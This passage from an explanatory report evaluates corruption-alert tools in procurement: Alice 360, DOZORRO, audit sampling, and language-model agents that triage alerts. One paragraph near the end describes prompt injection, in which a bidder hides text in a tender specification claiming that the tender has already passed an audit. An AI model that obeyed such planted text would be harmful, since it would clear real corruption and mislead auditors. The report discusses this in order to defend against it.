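Who judges an alert also matters. At the TCU, public managers validate a sample of the alerts on Parts and report what action they have taken. They know their own contracts, but some of them may be responsible for the problems flagged. Auditors would need to check some of these answers before using them to change a rule.

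### Why an office should audit cases that nobody flagged

Feedback from reviewed alerts can improve precision, but it doesn't cover corruption that the tool missed. This is the problem of selective labels again: a model that learns only from the cases it selected can give low scores to the kinds of corruption it misses, with steadily increasing confidence. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) reports that card companies deal with this by sending some randomly chosen transactions to analysts, whatever their score.

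An audit office can do the same and use the results to estimate how many corrupt cases it misses. Suppose it uses tool B, which flags 120 of the 200 corrupt tenders. Of the 9,684 unflagged tenders, 824 scored just below the threshold and 8,860 scored low. The office audits 200 from each group and finds ten corrupt tenders in the first and one in the second.

Each corrupt tender in the first sample represents about four in its group (824 ÷ 200), and the single corrupt tender in the second represents about 44 (8,860 ÷ 200). The office would estimate that it missed about 85 corrupt tenders, which puts the tool's sensitivity at 58 per cent, close to the true 60.

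The estimated sensitivity depends heavily on the one corrupt tender that the auditors found among those with low scores. It would have been 74 per cent if they had found none and 48 per cent if they had found two.

An office that reviews 300 flags a year can't add 400 such audits, but it could set aside 30 of its reviews for random cases. If 14 similar offices did so, they could pool 420 cases a year. Until they pool their results, each office would at least get an occasional look at cases that its rules don't cover. The sample has to be random, because auditors who choose "interesting" low-scoring cases will get an estimate that is too high.

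### How DOZORRO's team found violations in 89 of 165 procedures

In July 2025 DOZORRO's team analysed 165 procurement procedures and found violations in 89 of them, or 54 per cent, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *A July Record* (2025). This percentage measures the precision of DOZORRO's software only if the 165 were all the procedures it had flagged, or a random sample of them. If so, its precision was more than twice that in the small Brazilian sample of Alice's alerts.

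Transparency International Ukraine does not say how the team chose these procurements, but they were almost certainly not a random sample of all Ukrainian procurement. Their total estimated value was more than UAH 10 billion, an average of about UAH 61 million each. In 2023, Ukraine carried out more than 3.6 million procurements worth UAH 922.7 billion (Kyiv Independent, 2024), an average of about UAH 256,000 each.

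DOZORRO has chosen cases in more than one way. When it relaunched in July 2018, the plan was for software to pick out the most questionable tenders and for civil society groups to make the final decision, according to Transparency International Ukraine (2018). In April 2026 its analysts reviewed the seven largest tenders for veterans' centres and found possible overpricing in six, according to *How Ukraine Is Building Veteran Hubs* (2026). The 165 may therefore have been chosen using a model's scores, contract size, experienced analysts' judgment, or a mixture of these, so the 54 per cent is best read as the hit rate of the whole team.

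The hit rate also changes from month to month. Transparency International Ukraine's *March Results* gives the figures for March 2025 in the table.

| Month | Procurements analysed | Violations or potential violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 74 | 50 | 68% |
| July 2025 | 165 | 89 | 54% |
| September 2025 | 40 | 29 | 73% |
| July 2026 | 127 | 72 | 57% |

The share was lower in the two months when the team analysed more cases. One would expect this if the team starts with the most suspicious cases, but four months of data are too few to tell whether it does.

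A violation in these figures is often a price that DOZORRO's analysts consider too high, as in 74 of the 89 procedures from July 2025. Buyers sometimes dispute this. The Kharkiv department replied that the analysts had not allowed for how close the front line was, and the analysts accepted that missing delivery costs could explain part of the gap. But the price of steel pipes later fell from UAH 1,435 to UAH 254 per metre, which suggests that the analysts were right to be suspicious. In another case, near Kyiv, a municipal company accepted the calculations and quickly cut its contract by UAH 7.2 million.

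The reported savings also require careful interpretation. DOZORRO counted UAH 133 million in July 2025, but UAH 79.8 million of that came from cases where the authorities had opened criminal proceedings, so that money was under investigation and not necessarily saved.

A high hit rate is weak evidence about missed cases, because an agency can reach 100 per cent by auditing only the most obvious cases. Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) completed full audits of 83 asset declarations chosen by risk in July 2025 and found violations in all of them, according to its *Full audits of declarations for July 2025* (2025). In 42 per cent of the declarations, the violations included signs of inaccurate information or unjustified assets.

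The 2018 model, trained on experts' ratings of about 3,500 tenders, is also hard to assess. In the beta test, it helped identify 26 per cent more tenders with an unfounded choice of winner and 298 per cent more with collusion between bidders. Without the original counts, the second figure could mean a rise from one tender to four or from 100 to almost 400. The announcement also claimed "90% Accuracy" but did not explain how the developers measured it.

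### What Alice 360's 94.1 per cent measures

The TCU is replacing the machine-learning methods in Alice with generative AI. In *Alice360*, Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues report 94.1 per cent precision and 96.7 per cent accuracy from a pilot of the new system. These figures cannot be compared directly with an older sample in which 13 of 17 alerts were unfounded, because the two measure different things.

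Alice 360 checks for overpricing in several steps:

1. A language model extracts the description of an item from the tender documents.
2. A search finds past purchases with a similar meaning, even if the wording differs.
3. A language model checks whether those items are really comparable.
4. A statistical method compares the prices.
5. The system reports a level of risk and its reasons, or "inconclusive" if it has fewer than three comparable items.

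In the pilot, teams at the TCU and state audit courts checked whether the system had correctly retrieved similar items for information technology, medicines and fuels. The 94.1 per cent figure therefore applies to the second and third steps. If the system returns 17 past purchases as matches for a laptop, about 16 of them are correct.

A price alert can be unfounded even if the system matches every item correctly. A laptop may cost more because the price includes a long warranty or delivery to a remote town. And if all the suppliers in a region have overcharged for years, the comparison prices will also be too high, and the system may raise no alert. Good price alerts require accurate matching, but matching can't show whether anyone did anything wrong.

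Mendonça and colleagues describe the sample as limited and expect results to be better for standardised goods than for more varied ones. They plan to measure false positives, recall and triage time in the next cycle, when the system will run every night. Those results could be compared with the earlier findings on Alice.

The new system may not reduce the workload by itself. In the year to July 2024, Brazil's national procurement portal listed purchases worth about R$591 billion, and Mendonça and colleagues say the platform could prioritise about R$133 billion of them, more than a fifth of the total. The courts will therefore still have to rank the alerts. Each court can set its own thresholds, and a court that does so without considering how many staff it has could recreate the overload that auditors complained about with the original tool.

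### Language models as first readers

A language model can also read an alert before a person does, fetch records and recommend whether to close it. In CORTEX, Wei and colleagues divided this work among several language-model agents, which are programs that can use tools and pass results to one another. One agent chooses the checks that suit the alert, others query the company's records, and another combines the evidence into a report. If the result of any check is to escalate, the whole alert goes to a person. This rule protects against missed cases, but false alarms from the separate checks add up, as they do in a system with many red flags.

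Wei and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 14.2 per cent for CORTEX, compared with 24.9 per cent for a single model with the same tools and 29.8 per cent for one without tools. The main text does not name the underlying model. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert, more than three times as long as the single model with tools. At that rate, an office with 60 alerts a week would need less than three hours of computing.

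However, it is unclear which error improved. Wei and colleagues define the false-positive rate as "computed on non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth". Taken literally, those are real alerts that the system dismissed, which are misses rather than false alarms. They say they also measured recall, which would settle the question, but they don't report it in the main results. For an anti-corruption agency, the number of real cases that the system dismisses is the most important figure.

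Shuster and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, to investigate card payments. Their system plans an investigation, writes code to retrieve the cardholder's other transactions, draws charts and interprets them. It repeats this until further checks seem unlikely to change its conclusion. They applied it to the 1,500 payments that an existing fraud detector had classified with the least certainty, in data sets of around half a million. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, improved by 8.7 to 8.8 per cent.

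This suggests sending borderline cases to a language model, because a second reading is most likely to change those decisions. Newer models may do better than GPT-5 mini. But the researchers already knew which payments were fraudulent, and an agency rarely has such complete information about corruption. A tender may also have hundreds of pages and a history known only to local officials, while a payment has a few standard fields.

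Ndichu and colleagues examined 87 core studies, few of which include evidence from working security teams. They recommend measuring how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed rate of missed attacks, and testing it on alerts from a later period than the training data. Both tests would suit anti-corruption tools, the first because a filter can always shorten the queue by closing more alerts, and the second because officials change their methods over time.

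Wei and colleagues acknowledge that systems like theirs can be sensitive to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the material it reads. A bidder could hide text in a technical specification telling the model that the tender has already passed an audit. A model that reads documents from suspects should therefore not be able to close an alert based on those documents alone.

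### Should software close alerts by itself?

Critics of automatic closing worry that it hides missed warnings. An unread alert stays in the queue, where a manager can count it. When software closes alerts, the backlog shrinks and the precision of the remaining alerts may rise, so the office appears to be doing better even if the software has closed the most important one.

Wei and colleagues describe AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions which cybersecurity alerts to close as harmless and which to escalate as critical. They say that few misses have been reported for such systems. But if researchers use those same decisions to identify misses, they will not count an alert that the analysts wrongly dismissed. An anti-corruption tool trained this way could copy its reviewers' reluctance to accuse powerful people.

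Defenders of closing alerts automatically can reply that overloaded offices already miss serious warnings, and may miss fewer if they close some alerts by a known method. Suppose an office can review only 300 of tool A's 1,140 alerts. If it picks them at random, it leaves about 118 of the 160 corrupt tenders unread. If software first closes 840 alerts, wrongly including 10 per cent of the corrupt tenders, the office misses 16 of them and can review all 300 remaining alerts.

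Random picking is a weak benchmark, though, because an office that reviewed the 300 highest-scoring alerts would miss only about 46 corrupt tenders. Automatic closing is therefore worthwhile only if it wrongly closes the alerts on fewer than about 29 per cent of corrupt tenders, and an office cannot work out that share from a vendor's figure for time saved.

Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts would let the office estimate how many corrupt tenders the software had wrongly closed. If 16 of the 840 closed alerts involved corrupt tenders, a sample of 100 would contain about two of them. If 80 did, the sample would contain nine or ten, and the office would know it had a serious problem. The software should also keep every closed alert and the reasons for closing it, reopen an alert when a new one concerns the same firm, and never close the signals on the urgent list.

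The reply is convincing for a badly overloaded office with many similar alerts, provided it adopts these safeguards. The critics are right if the office skips the random sample, because nobody would then know which alerts the software had closed by mistake. But a sample of 100 would use a third of this office's 300 reviews, so an agency with only two or three analysts may do better to work down a ranked list and leave the unread alerts open.
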